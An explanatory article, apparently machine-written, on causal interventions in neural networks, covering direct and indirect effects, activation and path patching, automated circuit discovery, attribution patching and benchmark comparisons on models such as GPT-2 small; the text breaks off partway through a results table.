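# Indirect effects and side effects of interventions on neural networks: how they are mapped and how causal claims are checked

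## Interventions, direct effects and indirect effects

A neural network is a long sequence of arithmetic steps, and whoever runs it can read and overwrite any intermediate number. An intervention is a change to one part of this computation. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks produce their outputs, make such a change, let the rest of the computation run, and compare the new output with the original.

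Later components of a neural network take the results of earlier ones as input, so an intervention on one component usually changes what happens further on. The indirect effect is the portion of the intervention's effect that travels through other components. The intervention may also have side effects, which are changes to outputs or behaviours that the researcher did not mean to alter. Both affect what an experiment can prove about the component under study and whether anyone can safely use the same intervention to correct a model's behaviour.

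The vocabulary for separating direct from indirect effects comes from papers in epidemiology and the statistics of causation, published in 1992 and 2001. Jesse Vig and colleagues applied it to language models in 2020 in a study of gender bias.

### The transformer as a graph

Most of the experiments are on transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. A stack of layers then processes the vectors. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a block of simple units called neurons that works on each position separately. A matrix converts the final vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for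 the next token.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out a description of this architecture that suits causal experiments well. At each token position there is a running vector, the residual stream, with hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Every block reads from the stream through a linear projection and writes to it by adding a vector. Nothing else happens to the stream, so at any depth it equals a plain sum:

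residual stream = token embedding + everything that earlier blocks have written

The attention block divides further into heads that run in parallel. Ordinary code joins the outputs of all heads into one vector and multiplies it by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that the result is the same if each head's output is multiplied by its own slice of the matrix and added to the stream separately. Researchers can therefore treat a single head as a component, a part of the network that they can change on its own. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use because it is small, has 144 heads.

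Components are the nodes of a graph, and an edge runs from each component to every later one that can read its output. A component's output stays in the residual stream unless a later component cancels it, so edges can span many layers. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, treat this graph as a causal graph, in which any component between input and output is a mediator of the input's effect. The residual stream also carries information around every component, so the embedding and the outputs of all other heads reach later layers without passing through a given head, however important that head is.

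### Ways of intervening

Interventions differ mainly in the value that replaces the original. Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. This is convenient but arbitrary. Mueller and colleagues point out that a neuron's usual value may be far from zero, in which case zero is an unusual signal. Mean ablation inserts the component's average output over a set of texts, which keeps the part of its contribution that is constant across inputs and removes the part that varies. Resample ablation inserts the value the component takes on another input, often one chosen at random.

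Ablation shows whether a component matters for a task, but not which information in it matters. Activation patching is more selective because it copies in a value from a run on an input chosen to differ from the first in one respect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in" in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Copying activations from a run on "The Louvre is in" identifies the components that deal with the landmark, while copying them from a run on the same sentence in Italian identifies those that deal with the language. The method misses components that behave alike on both prompts, even if the model needs them.

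*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the procedure in three runs. First, the model processes a clean prompt, and the researcher stores its activations. Next, it processes a corrupted prompt, one altered so that the right answer changes or disappears. Then it processes the corrupted prompt again with one stored clean activation in place. If the model now gives the clean answer, that activation was enough to restore it. This is called denoising. In the reverse procedure, noising, the researcher puts a corrupted activation into the clean run and checks whether the answer gets worse.

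Noising and denoising can identify different components. If an output requires two components at once, as in a logical AND, noising finds both because corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising finds neither because restoring only one doesn't bring the behaviour back. If either component suffices, as in a logical OR, denoising finds both and noising finds neither. Heimersheim and Nanda also warn that restoring a late component from the clean run can bring back the whole behaviour even when most of the mechanism lies upstream, because that component's activation already reflects the clean computation before it.

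How the researcher corrupts the prompt matters as well. Zhang and Nanda compared two methods on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, a larger model of the same family. One added random noise to the embeddings of the subject, and the other swapped the subject for a similar one. The peak effect of restoring the MLP layers was two to five times as large with noise as with swapped subjects. When no suitable pair of prompts exists, researchers can still use zero ablation. The software library *reward-lens* (2026), built for studying models that score text, includes it for such cases, with the caution that zeros are off-distribution by construction, meaning the network does not reach such states on ordinary inputs.

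Researchers use steering and weight editing more often to change a model than to examine it. Steering adds a vector to the activations while the model runs, so that a state h becomes h + αv, where v is a direction the researcher takes to represent some feature (a property of the input or of the computation) and α sets the strength. Weight editing changes the model's parameters, replacing a matrix W with W + ΔW. Unlike an ablation, which ends with the run, a weight edit stays in place for every later input, including those nobody tested, so side effects are a much more pressing concern.

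### Measuring the output

A standard test case is indirect object identification, or IOI. Given "Mary and John went to the park. John handed the ball to", a competent model continues with "Mary". The usual measure here is the logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one:

LD = logit(Mary) − logit(John)

Zhang and Nanda express a denoising result as the share of the lost difference that the patch restores:

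restored share = (LD in patched run − LD in corrupted run) / (LD in clean run − LD in corrupted run)

A value of 1 means full recovery and 0 means none. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most because it fits the additive structure of the residual stream. Apart from a rescaling step before the output, each component adds its own amount to the difference. Probabilities are less suitable because a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability of the answer by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability. The logit difference can also mislead. A patch that merely damages the model flattens the output, which lowers the wrong answer's logit and can look like a recovery of the right answer. Checking the two logits separately reveals when this has happened.

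The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) compares the entire output with the original:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(token) · log [P(token) / Q(token)]

P is the clean distribution over next tokens, Q is the distribution after the intervention, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. KL divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical. It increases whether the intervention improves or damages the predictions, and it also includes changes that are irrelevant to the task. The choice between logit difference and KL divergence determines which side effects a researcher can find. An intervention that raises the logits of "Mary" and "John" equally, or that scrambles only the logits of other tokens, does not change the logit difference. KL divergence reflects these changes, but only on the prompts the researcher has run.

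### Three questions about one intervention

An experimenter might want to know three things that are easy to confuse. One is which other components change when the chosen one does, and how much of the effect goes through each. The answer is a causal graph of the routes inside the network.

Another question is which other behaviours the intervention changes. Answering it requires testing the model on tasks that the intervention was not aimed at. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) use such tests to score circuits, which are subgraphs that researchers propose as the mechanism of a behaviour. Their "kill" score is the performance loss on the target task from patching the circuit, as a fraction of the loss from patching every candidate component. Their "net" score is the kill score minus the average loss on the other tasks. A circuit with a kill score of 0.9 and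 an average loss of 0.6 on other tasks has a net score of 0.3, which suggests that it contains general-purpose machinery.

The size of an effect doesn't show whether it comes from the feature named in the claim. Mueller and colleagues describe a neuron that detects the word "dog". Ablating it may well lower the probability of "is" relative to "are" after a singular subject, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that the neuron helps the model track grammatical number, when it only detects that word.

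These questions need separate answers. An ablation can disturb fifty later heads without affecting any other task, and a change that affects the output directly can still impair performance on several other tasks. In either case, the researcher may have misidentified the feature.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

Direct and indirect effects have exact definitions. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, considered how to separate the direct effect of an exposure on disease from its effects through an intermediate variable. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, generalized the problem and illustrated it with a drug that acts on a disease but also causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may act on the disease itself or alter the strength of the drug. The problem is to determine how much of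 the recovery is due to the drug and how much to the aspirin.

Let T be the cause, with a reference value t₀ (no drug) and a new value t₁ (drug). Let M be the intermediate variable, here the amount of aspirin, and M(t) the amount the patient would take under treatment t. Let Y be the outcome. The three effects are:

Total effect: TE = Y(t₁) − Y(t₀)

Natural direct effect: NDE = Y(t₁, M(t₀)) − Y(t₀)

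Natural indirect effect: NIE = Y(t₀, M(t₁)) − Y(t₀)

For the direct effect, the patient receives the drug but takes the amount of aspirin they would have taken without the drug. For the indirect effect, the patient goes without the drug but takes the amount of aspirin they would have taken with it. For a population, Pearl averages each effect over its members.

"Natural" distinguishes this effect from the controlled direct effect, for which the experimenter fixes everybody's aspirin at the same dose. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and whom the drug helps only in the presence of aspirin. Her natural direct effect is zero, because she would take no aspirin without treatment, but her controlled direct effect at a positive dose is not zero. Indirect effects have no controlled version, because holding variables fixed cannot switch off the direct path from cause to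 outcome.

These definitions are hard to apply in medicine. The term Y(t₁, M(t₀)) describes a patient who takes the drug together with the amount of aspirin she would have taken without the drug. A doctor who gives her the drug never observes that amount. Pearl, following Robins and Greenland, notes that one would have to test the same people twice, with and without treatment, which is seldom feasible. Robins and Greenland show that randomising the exposure alone cannot separate direct and indirect effects without special assumptions, even in a crossover trial, where each patient receives both treatments in turn. Pearl's theorems state the form such assumptions must take. Roughly, once the analyst has accounted for suitable background variables, the amount of aspirin a patient would take at the reference treatment must carry no further information about how that patient responds to a given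 combination of drug and aspirin.

A researcher can run the same prompt through the same network weights as often as needed and get the same result up to rounding. To obtain Y(t₁, M(t₀)), the researcher runs the model under t₀ and stores M, then runs it under t₁ while overwriting M with the stored values, and reads off Y. Two runs per prompt give this quantity for each prompt as well as for the average, whereas statisticians studying patients can only estimate it under assumptions.

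That removes the problem of estimating the effect, but searching can still take a lot of compute, since the 144 heads of GPT-2 small alone form about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets. The answers hold for the prompts and replacement values used in the experiment. Mixing values from two conditions may also put the network in a state that no real input would produce.

### A worked network

A network small enough for mental arithmetic shows how these quantities behave. It has an input x, three components, a target output Y and an unrelated output Z:

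A = x

B = max(0, x − A)

C = 0.5A

Y = 2A + 1.5B + C

Z = 3 + C

At x = 1, A equals 1, B equals 0 and C equals 0.5, so Y is 2.5 and Z is 3.5. The researcher now sets A to zero. In the definitions above, A is the cause T, with t₀ = 1 and t₁ = 0, and B and C are the mediators. The table lists the values used to compute Y in each experiment.

| Experiment at x = 1 | A | B | C | Y | Change in Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
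| Nothing altered | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | |
| A set to zero, B and C recompute | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | −1.0 |
| A set to zero, B and C held at their original values | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −2.0 |
| Y receives the original A, only B responds to the ablation | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 4.0 | +1.5 |
| Y receives the original A, only C responds to the ablation | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| B alone set to zero | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
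| A and B both set to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2.5 |

The total effect on Y is −1.0, made up of a direct effect of −2.0, a gain of 1.5 through B and a loss of 0.5 through C. A researcher who looked only at the total would estimate A's contribution at half its direct effect. This happens because B is inactive while A works and becomes active when A fails, which is a simple example of self-repair.

Single ablations also fail to reveal B, because its output is already zero and removing it alone changes nothing. Removing A alone causes a drop of 1.0. Adding the two effects gives a predicted drop of 1.0 for removing both, but the actual drop is 2.5.

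The ablation lowers Z from 3.5 to 3.0, although Z was not its target. A has no direct connection to Z, so the whole side effect of −0.5 passes through C. A researcher who measured only Y would miss it, but tracing the routes from A would show that Z could change. Holding C at 0.5 during the ablation would prevent the side effect.

This arithmetic doesn't determine what A represents. At x = 1, a component that copies x, one that computes x² and one that outputs 1 if x is positive all have the value 1, so every row of the table would be the same whichever of these A was.

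### When the parts do not add up

In the worked network, the direct effect of −2.0 and the indirect effect of +1.0 add up to the total effect. Pearl derives this sum for linear models. B contains a maximum, so the network is not linear, but the sum still holds because Y adds A's own term to the terms from B and C, and the size of each term does not depend on the others.

Now let Y also contain the product A·C, so that

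Y = 2A + 1.5B + C + A·C

The unaltered network gives Y = 3.0. Setting A to zero and letting everything else respond gives Y = 1.5, a total effect of −1.5. Setting A to zero while holding B and C at their original values of 0 and 0.5 gives Y = 0.5, so the natural direct effect is −2.5. Keeping A at 1 in the formula while giving B and C the values they would take under the ablation, 1 and 0, gives Y = 3.5, so the natural indirect effect is +0.5. The direct and indirect effects now sum to −2.0, which is 0.5 below the total effect.

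The product accounts for the gap. It is worth 0.5 in the unaltered network and disappears if either of its factors does. The direct effect includes its loss because A is gone, and the indirect effect includes the same loss because C is gone, but the network loses it only once. The exact relation therefore needs a third term, the interaction:

TE = NDE + NIE + INT

INT = Y(t₁) − Y(t₁, M(t₀)) − Y(t₀, M(t₁)) + Y(t₀) = 1.5 − 0.5 − 3.5 + 3.0 = +0.5

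Pearl's theorem avoids the third term by reversing the direct effect. The total effect equals the indirect effect of going from t₀ to t₁ minus the direct effect of going from t₁ back to t₀. In the example, restoring A in the formula for Y while B and C stay at their post-ablation values raises Y from 1.5 to 3.5, so the reversed direct effect is 2.0. Subtracting this from the indirect effect of 0.5 gives the correct total of −1.5.

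Other papers restore the sum by changing a definition. *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (Ban, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) measures effects as logarithms of odds ratios and computes the indirect effect with the input already at its new value. Robins and Greenland call this the total indirect effect, and they call Pearl's version the pure indirect effect. With the total version, the direct and indirect effects always add up to the total effect, even when there is an interaction. This also works without logarithms. With plain differences in the example, the direct effect of −2.5 and the total indirect effect of +1.0 add up to −1.5. The indirect effect now includes the interaction, so a paper whose direct and indirect effects add up exactly has chosen which of them includes it.

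The same choice is implicit in activation patching, where the two prompts are the two values of the cause and the patched component is the mediator. Denoising yields Pearl's natural indirect effect (NIE), with the corrupted prompt as reference. Noising yields the total indirect effect, which includes the interaction. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove this for transformers in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. They use "NIE" for the noising quantity and "PIE" for Pearl's NIE, which can mislead readers.

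In GPT-2 small, the measured effect of a head can differ greatly depending on the direction of patching. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues patched head 9 in layer 9 on 1,000 pairs of indirect object identification (IOI) prompts. Putting the head's clean output into the corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.58. Putting its corrupted output into the clean run lowered the logit difference by 0.29. The interaction of −2.28 nearly cancels the head's own contribution, and the head drops from first to twelfth in a ranking of all heads.

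The size of the interaction depends on the prompts. When the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, the rankings of heads by noising and by denoising correlated at 0.92. When it used three unrelated names, the correlation fell to 0.51, and to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues derive a bound that explains this pattern. The interaction can be no larger than the product of three factors: the change in the component, the change in everything that bypasses it, and the curvature of the computation downstream. Similar prompts keep the first two factors small.

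The interaction is also small in hand-built test networks. In 99 of 129 transformers compiled from short programs for the benchmark InterpBench, it was below 0.00001 for every component and input pair. Good results on those networks are therefore weak evidence that a method handles interaction in a trained language model.

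## From single components to a graph of connections, from 2020

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues measured how much of GPT-2's gender bias passes through each neuron or attention head. They applied Pearl's definitions, treating the prompt as the cause and the neuron or head as the mediator.

For a prompt such as "The nurse said that", they measure bias as the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she". In their worked example, the model gives "he" 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raises the ratio to 13.1. They report the total effect as a proportional change, here 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. To find a neuron's indirect effect, they keep "nurse" in the prompt and set only that neuron to the value it has when the word is "man".

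The neuron experiments used 2,873 prompts, made by combining 17 sentence templates with 169 professions. For attention heads, Vig and colleagues chose ambiguous sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which can continue with "was caring", referring to the nurse, or "was screaming", referring to the farmer. The intervention replaces "she" with "he", and the mediator is the head's attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token contributes to the head's output.

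The average total effect on the profession prompts was 112 in GPT-2 small and 0.12 in a copy with random weights, so the bias comes from training. On the ambiguous sentences, changing 10 of the 144 heads together had as much effect as changing all of them, and the first six heads that the search selected were in layers 4 and 5. Vig and colleagues also found that the sum of the heads' separate effects differed by 0.7% to 11.3% from the effect of changing every head at once, so the heads work almost independently on this task.

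### Why a list is not a graph

A ranking of components by indirect effect doesn't show how they connect. For example, consider a chain in which A = x, B = 2A and Y = B, and a parallel network in which A = x, B = x and Y = 2A + 2B. The researcher starts at x = 1 and gives one component the value it would take at x = 0. In both networks, changing either A or B lowers Y by 2, so the effects are identical even though A feeds B only in the chain. Changing both components at once lowers Y by 2 in the chain and by 4 in the parallel network.

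To tell such cases apart, researchers have to change what one component sends to another without changing what it sends elsewhere. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced path patching to do this in *Interpretability in the Wild*, a study of how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects.

The connections between heads come in several forms. A head computes a query at the position where it will write, and a key at each position it can read. The match between query and key sets how strongly the head attends to that position, and the value is the information it copies from there. An earlier head can influence a later one through its query, its key or its value. Path patching measures one such connection, from a sender to a receiver, as follows:

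1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a second prompt, and store all activations.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sender set to its value from the second prompt and every other head fixed at its original value. The MLPs and the rescaling steps recompute.
3. Record the query, key or value that the receiver computes in this run.
4. Run the original prompt once more, overwrite only that query, key or value with the recorded one, let everything after it recompute, and measure the change in the logit difference.

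Fixing the other heads at their original values blocks every route through them. The MLPs are recomputed, so a route from sender to receiver through an MLP still counts as part of the direct connection. If the receiver is the final residual stream state, the procedure measures the sender's direct effect on the logits, meaning the effect not mediated by other heads.

### The indirect object circuit

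Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. For the second prompt, Wang and colleagues used the same sentences with three unrelated names, so that no name repeats and there is no right answer. They then traced the computation backwards from the output.

Patching the direct connection from heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, then head) to the logits sharply lowered the logit difference. These "name mover" heads attend mainly to the indirect object and copy it. When Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would write if it attended to a single name, that name was among the top five tokens in more than 95% of samples, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised the logit difference, because these two heads lower the logit of the name they attend to.

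Wang and colleagues next looked for the heads that shape the name movers' queries, and found four in layers 7 and 8 that had a large effect through this connection. When they patched all four, the name movers paid more attention to the first mention of the subject (John, in "Mary and John went to the park. John handed the ball to"). These four "S-inhibition" heads therefore normally steer attention away from the repeated name. The researchers repeated the procedure on the S-inhibition heads' values, and then on the keys of the heads that feed into them, which gave a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes.

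| Class of heads | Where its output goes | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | Keys of the induction heads | Marks each token with the one before it |
| Induction and duplicate token | Values of the S-inhibition heads | Signals that a name has occurred before, and where |
| S-inhibition | Queries of the name movers | Steers attention away from the repeated name |
| Name mover | Logits | Copies the remaining name |
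| Negative name mover | Logits | Lowers the logit of that name |
| Backup name mover | Logits | Takes over when the name movers fail |

Path patching shows that two components are connected, but not what information passes between them. To examine what the S-inhibition heads send, Wang and colleagues patched in their output from prompts that changed the repeated name's position, its identity, or both. The resulting logit difference was close to 2.31p + 0.99t, where p is 1 for the original position and −1 for the reversed one, and t is 1 for the original name, 0 for a random name and −1 for the reversed one. These heads therefore mostly send information about where the repeated name first occurred.

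If GPT-2 small finds the answer by discarding repeated names, as the circuit suggests, it should fail when both names repeat. Adding a sentence that mentions the indirect object again made the model prefer the wrong name on 23.4% of prompts, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned the subject instead, the model was wrong on only 0.4%. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of these examples without the circuit.

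### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues also proposed three criteria for judging a circuit. Let F(M) be the full model's average logit difference, and let F(C) be the same average after mean-ablating everything outside circuit C.

Faithfulness requires the circuit's logit difference, F(C), to be close to the full model's, F(M). For the 26-head circuit, the gap was 0.46, so it kept 87% of the model's logit difference.

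**Completeness** requires that removing the same components from the circuit and the model affects both similarly. For every subset K of the circuit, |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small, where ∖K means "with K removed". Suppose a model contains two copies of a mechanism, either of which is enough. A circuit with only one copy is perfectly faithful but incomplete, because removing that copy stops the circuit from working while the model still works using the other.

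**Minimality** requires every component to have an effect. For each component v, there should be some subset K for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large. The choice of K matters for redundant components, because removing one has an effect only once its duplicates are gone.

Every head in the indirect object circuit passed the minimality test, though some had an effect of only about 1% of the original logit difference. In the completeness test, the gap was small for random subsets and for whole classes of heads, but a greedy search, which added one component at a time to widen the gap, found subsets with a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to check them all.

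A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model on faithfulness, closer than the 26-head circuit did. But it failed the completeness test much more easily, on both random subsets and whole classes of heads. Choosing between the two circuits on faithfulness alone would therefore favor the one that leaves out more of the mechanism.

### Testing whole routes

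Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of routes from input to output. Take a network with two blocks, f₀ and f₁, that both add to a residual stream:

output = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each route. Giving each route its own copy of the input makes them separately adjustable:

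output = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

To test whether f₁ uses f₀'s output, the researcher changes x₃ and keeps the other copies fixed. Patching f₀ as a whole would also alter the route through x₁.

A hypothesis in this framework is a set of routes that supposedly matter. The researcher feeds the original text into those routes and a different text into all others, then measures the average change in the model's loss (its prediction error). The proportion explained is 1 minus the ratio of this change to the average change when none of the routes under study receive the original text.

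Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied the test to induction, the tendency to continue "A B … A" with "B". Elhage and colleagues had attributed it to two heads in sequence, one that marks each token with its predecessor and one that looks up that mark. In a two-layer model without MLPs, the routes in this account explained only 28.2% of the effect of the induction heads. Adding routes through other first-layer heads at the same positions raised this to 48.6%, and including a few earlier tokens brought it to 55.2%. One of the heads also favours any earlier token of a type that often recurs, whatever came before it. Adding routes for this behaviour raised the figure to 73.5%.

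A high score shows that a set of routes is sufficient, but the set may still be incomplete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of identical components that decide an output by majority vote. Any majority of them gets a perfect score, so the test doesn't reveal the other components.

There are also too many routes to test each one. At each layer of GPT-2 small, a route passes through one of 12 heads or bypasses them all, and then passes through the MLP or bypasses it. That gives 26¹² (about 10¹⁷) routes, even without separating token positions or queries, keys and values. Automated methods therefore score individual edges instead of whole routes.

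### Automated search and its cost

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm they named ACDC. It starts with the whole graph and works from the output back to the input. At each component it goes through the incoming edges one at a time:

1. Replace what the edge carries with its value on a corrupted prompt.
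2. Compute the KL divergence between the full model's output and the output of the reduced graph.
3. If the divergence has risen by less than a threshold τ, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise restore it.

The architecture of GPT-2 small gives it about 32,000 edges. Before layer l, counting from zero, there are 1 + 13l components: the embedding, plus 12 heads and an MLP for each earlier layer. Each of these components has three edges to every head in layer l, one each for the query, key and value inputs, and one edge to the layer's MLP. The MLP also receives an edge from each of the 12 heads in its own layer. Summing over the 12 layers and adding the 157 edges into the output gives 32,491.

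ACDC runs at least one forward pass over the prompts for each edge, so one search takes more than 32,000 passes. The passes have to run in order because each decision about an edge depends on the earlier ones. The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components, so a model with twice as many components needs about four times as many passes, and each pass takes more computation.

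Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on circuits that researchers had found by hand. One circuit handles prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which the manual study had also found. The results depended heavily on the measure of output. Conmy and colleagues scored agreement with the manual circuits by the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the indirect-object task, the score was 0.87 with KL divergence but 0.59 with the task's own measure. On the number task, the same change lowered it from 0.85 to 0.46. The manual circuits are also an imperfect standard, because the researchers may have missed edges or included too many.

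ACDC tended to miss the negative name movers, which it recovered only at very low thresholds. It also makes errors when edges are redundant. If either of two edges is enough, removing the first changes nothing, so ACDC drops it and then keeps the second, which has become essential. The final graph contains only one of the two edges, and the order of the search determines which one.

### Estimating every edge at once

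Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, avoids the separate runs by estimating their results from a gradient. Let a be an activation, δ the change that patching would make to it, and M the measure of output, such as the logit difference. The exact effect of the patch is

Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

For a small δ, a first-order Taylor expansion gives the approximation

Δ̂ = ∇M(a) · δ

Two forward passes supply the values of δ. One backward pass, the calculation that training uses to adjust weights, gives the gradient for every activation in the network. According to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), the procedure needs only these three passes, however many components there are.

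Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied this to edges. The input to a component v is a sum of what earlier components have written. Replacing the contribution of component u, and nothing else, changes that input by u′ − u, where u′ is u's output on the other prompt. The score of the edge is therefore

score(u → v) = (u′ − u) · ∂M/∂(input to v)

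Edge attribution patching ranks the edges by the absolute value of this score and keeps the top k. Syed and colleagues used task-specific measures because the method cannot use KL divergence from the original output. That divergence is at its minimum of zero in the unaltered model, so its gradient there is zero and every edge would score zero.

The worked network from earlier shows where the approximation fails. In that network, Y = 2A + 1.5B + C, with B = max(0, x − A) and C = 0.5A. At x = 1, B is inactive and software treats its slope as zero. The gradient of Y with respect to A is then 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, so attribution patching predicts that setting A to zero will lower Y by 2.5. The actual drop is 1.0, because B becomes active as A falls, and the gradient at the starting point does not capture that change.

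Integrated gradients reduce the error by averaging the gradient at several points between the original and the patched value. With five equal steps from A = 1, the gradient is 2.5 at the first point and 1.0 at the other four, which gives a predicted drop of 1.3. In 2024, Michael Hanna and colleagues combined this averaging with edge attribution patching in a method called EAP-IG.

### Where the approximation error comes from

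Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, derived the error of the first-order estimate. If M is smooth along the patch, then

Δ − Δ̂ = ½ δᵀHδ + Φ(δ)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of M with respect to the activation, so the first term measures curvature in the direction of the patch. The remainder Φ is at most L₃‖δ‖³/6, where L₃ is an upper bound on how fast the curvature changes between the original and patched activations.

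Calculating H in full would take a lot of compute, but the error term depends only on the product Hδ. The researcher computes the gradient g = ∇M, takes the dot product g · δ, and differentiates the result, which requires one more backward pass. Adding ½ δᵀHδ to the original estimate leaves only the cubic remainder. When δ is large, splitting the patch into K steps and correcting each one reduces the bound on the remainder by a factor of K².

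The same term tells a researcher which estimates to distrust. Zhang and Wang define a reliability score

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|Δ̂|)

which is close to zero when the first-order estimate is sound and close to one when the error may be as large as the estimate. On Pythia-410M, a small open model, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. It was a rough filter, however, as only 36% of the estimates it flagged were that bad.

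Earlier attempts to correct the first-order estimate used local curvature, which is the curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole downstream network was 2 to 66 times as large and almost uncorrelated with local curvature (r = 0.04). Correcting with local curvature raised the error above 750%. The first-order estimate therefore goes wrong mainly because of how later components respond, which a researcher cannot detect by inspecting the patched component.

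The correction helped on most tasks, but unevenly. Zhang and Wang measured the average error on the five components with the largest true effects. On the indirect-object task in Llama-3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, the error fell from 19.8% to 8.4% with one correction and to 3.5% with five steps. On Pythia-410M, one correction raised the error from 22.3% to 47.5%, because the patch was too large for a second-order expansion, while five steps lowered it to 18.0%. For factual recall in Google's Gemma-2 2B, five steps reduced the error only from 51.7% to 40.7%.

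Such errors can determine whether a component is included in a circuit. Head 4.11 of GPT-2 small, one of the previous token heads in the indirect object circuit, ranks 7th among all heads by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching. Its reliability score of 1.32 indicates the problem, and the correction moves it up to 12th. The correction assumes a smooth activation function, such as GPT-2's. It would add nothing in the worked network, because the function max(0, x − A) has a corner and no curvature on either side.

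### One graph from a single run

All these methods need a second prompt, which does not exist for every behaviour. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, propose a graph that requires only one ordinary run. Their method relies on heads and MLPs having the same form: each computes scores, converts them into weights, and uses those weights to sum stored values. The weights are attention to earlier positions in a head and neuron activations in an MLP. If the weights are held at their values from the run, every component becomes a linear function of the residual stream, which is itself a sum. Chen and colleagues can then divide credit for the predicted token among the components that contributed to it, divide each component's share among those that fed it, and continue back to the input tokens.

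The same graph provides three kinds of information that normally need separate methods. The strength of an edge shows how much one component influences the scores of another. A chain of edges shows the route to the output. The credit that reaches each input token shows how far that token supported or opposed the prediction.

Chen and colleagues checked each reading against an established test. In five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, edge strengths within layers correlated at 0.72 to 0.96 with the damage from cutting a component's output to later heads or MLPs. In GPT-2 small, the graph recovered the connections that Wang and colleagues had found by path patching. The S-inhibition heads had a median rank of 1 among the heads that feed the name movers' queries and 10 among those that feed the keys. The token scores were also better than chance at identifying the tokens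 the model needed for its prediction.

The graph measures contribution, however, and a component can contribute a lot without being necessary. Components in the first layer received high credit on nearly every prompt, and Chen and colleagues left them out when they ranked the heads of the indirect object circuit. On prompts in which no name repeats, the circuit's heads in layers 2 to 6 appeared 30 to 70 percentage points less often among the sources of credit, while the first-layer components hardly changed. This comparison distinguishes the circuit's heads from the first-layer components, but it requires a second prompt, which the method was meant to avoid.

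Because the weights are fixed, the graph also cannot show how the network responds to an intervention. In the example network, B is inactive during the ordinary run and would receive no credit, so the graph could not show that B makes up for the loss of A.

### Comparing the methods

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark to compare methods for finding circuits on the same models, prompts and measures. They define faithfulness as a ratio:

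f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

Here m is the logit difference, N the full network and ∅ the network with everything ablated. A circuit that matches the model has f = 1. Because any single circuit size would be arbitrary, each method produces circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges. The CPR score is the area under the curve of f against size, and it is higher when circuits include components that help the task. The CMD score is the area between that curve and the line f = 1, so its best value is 0. It also improves when a method finds components that work against the task.

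The table gives CMD scores from the standings published with the benchmark. The last column, for a network built to contain a known circuit, instead gives the area under the ROC curve, where higher is better.

| Method | Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | Indirect objects, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 8B | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
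| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | 0.28 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
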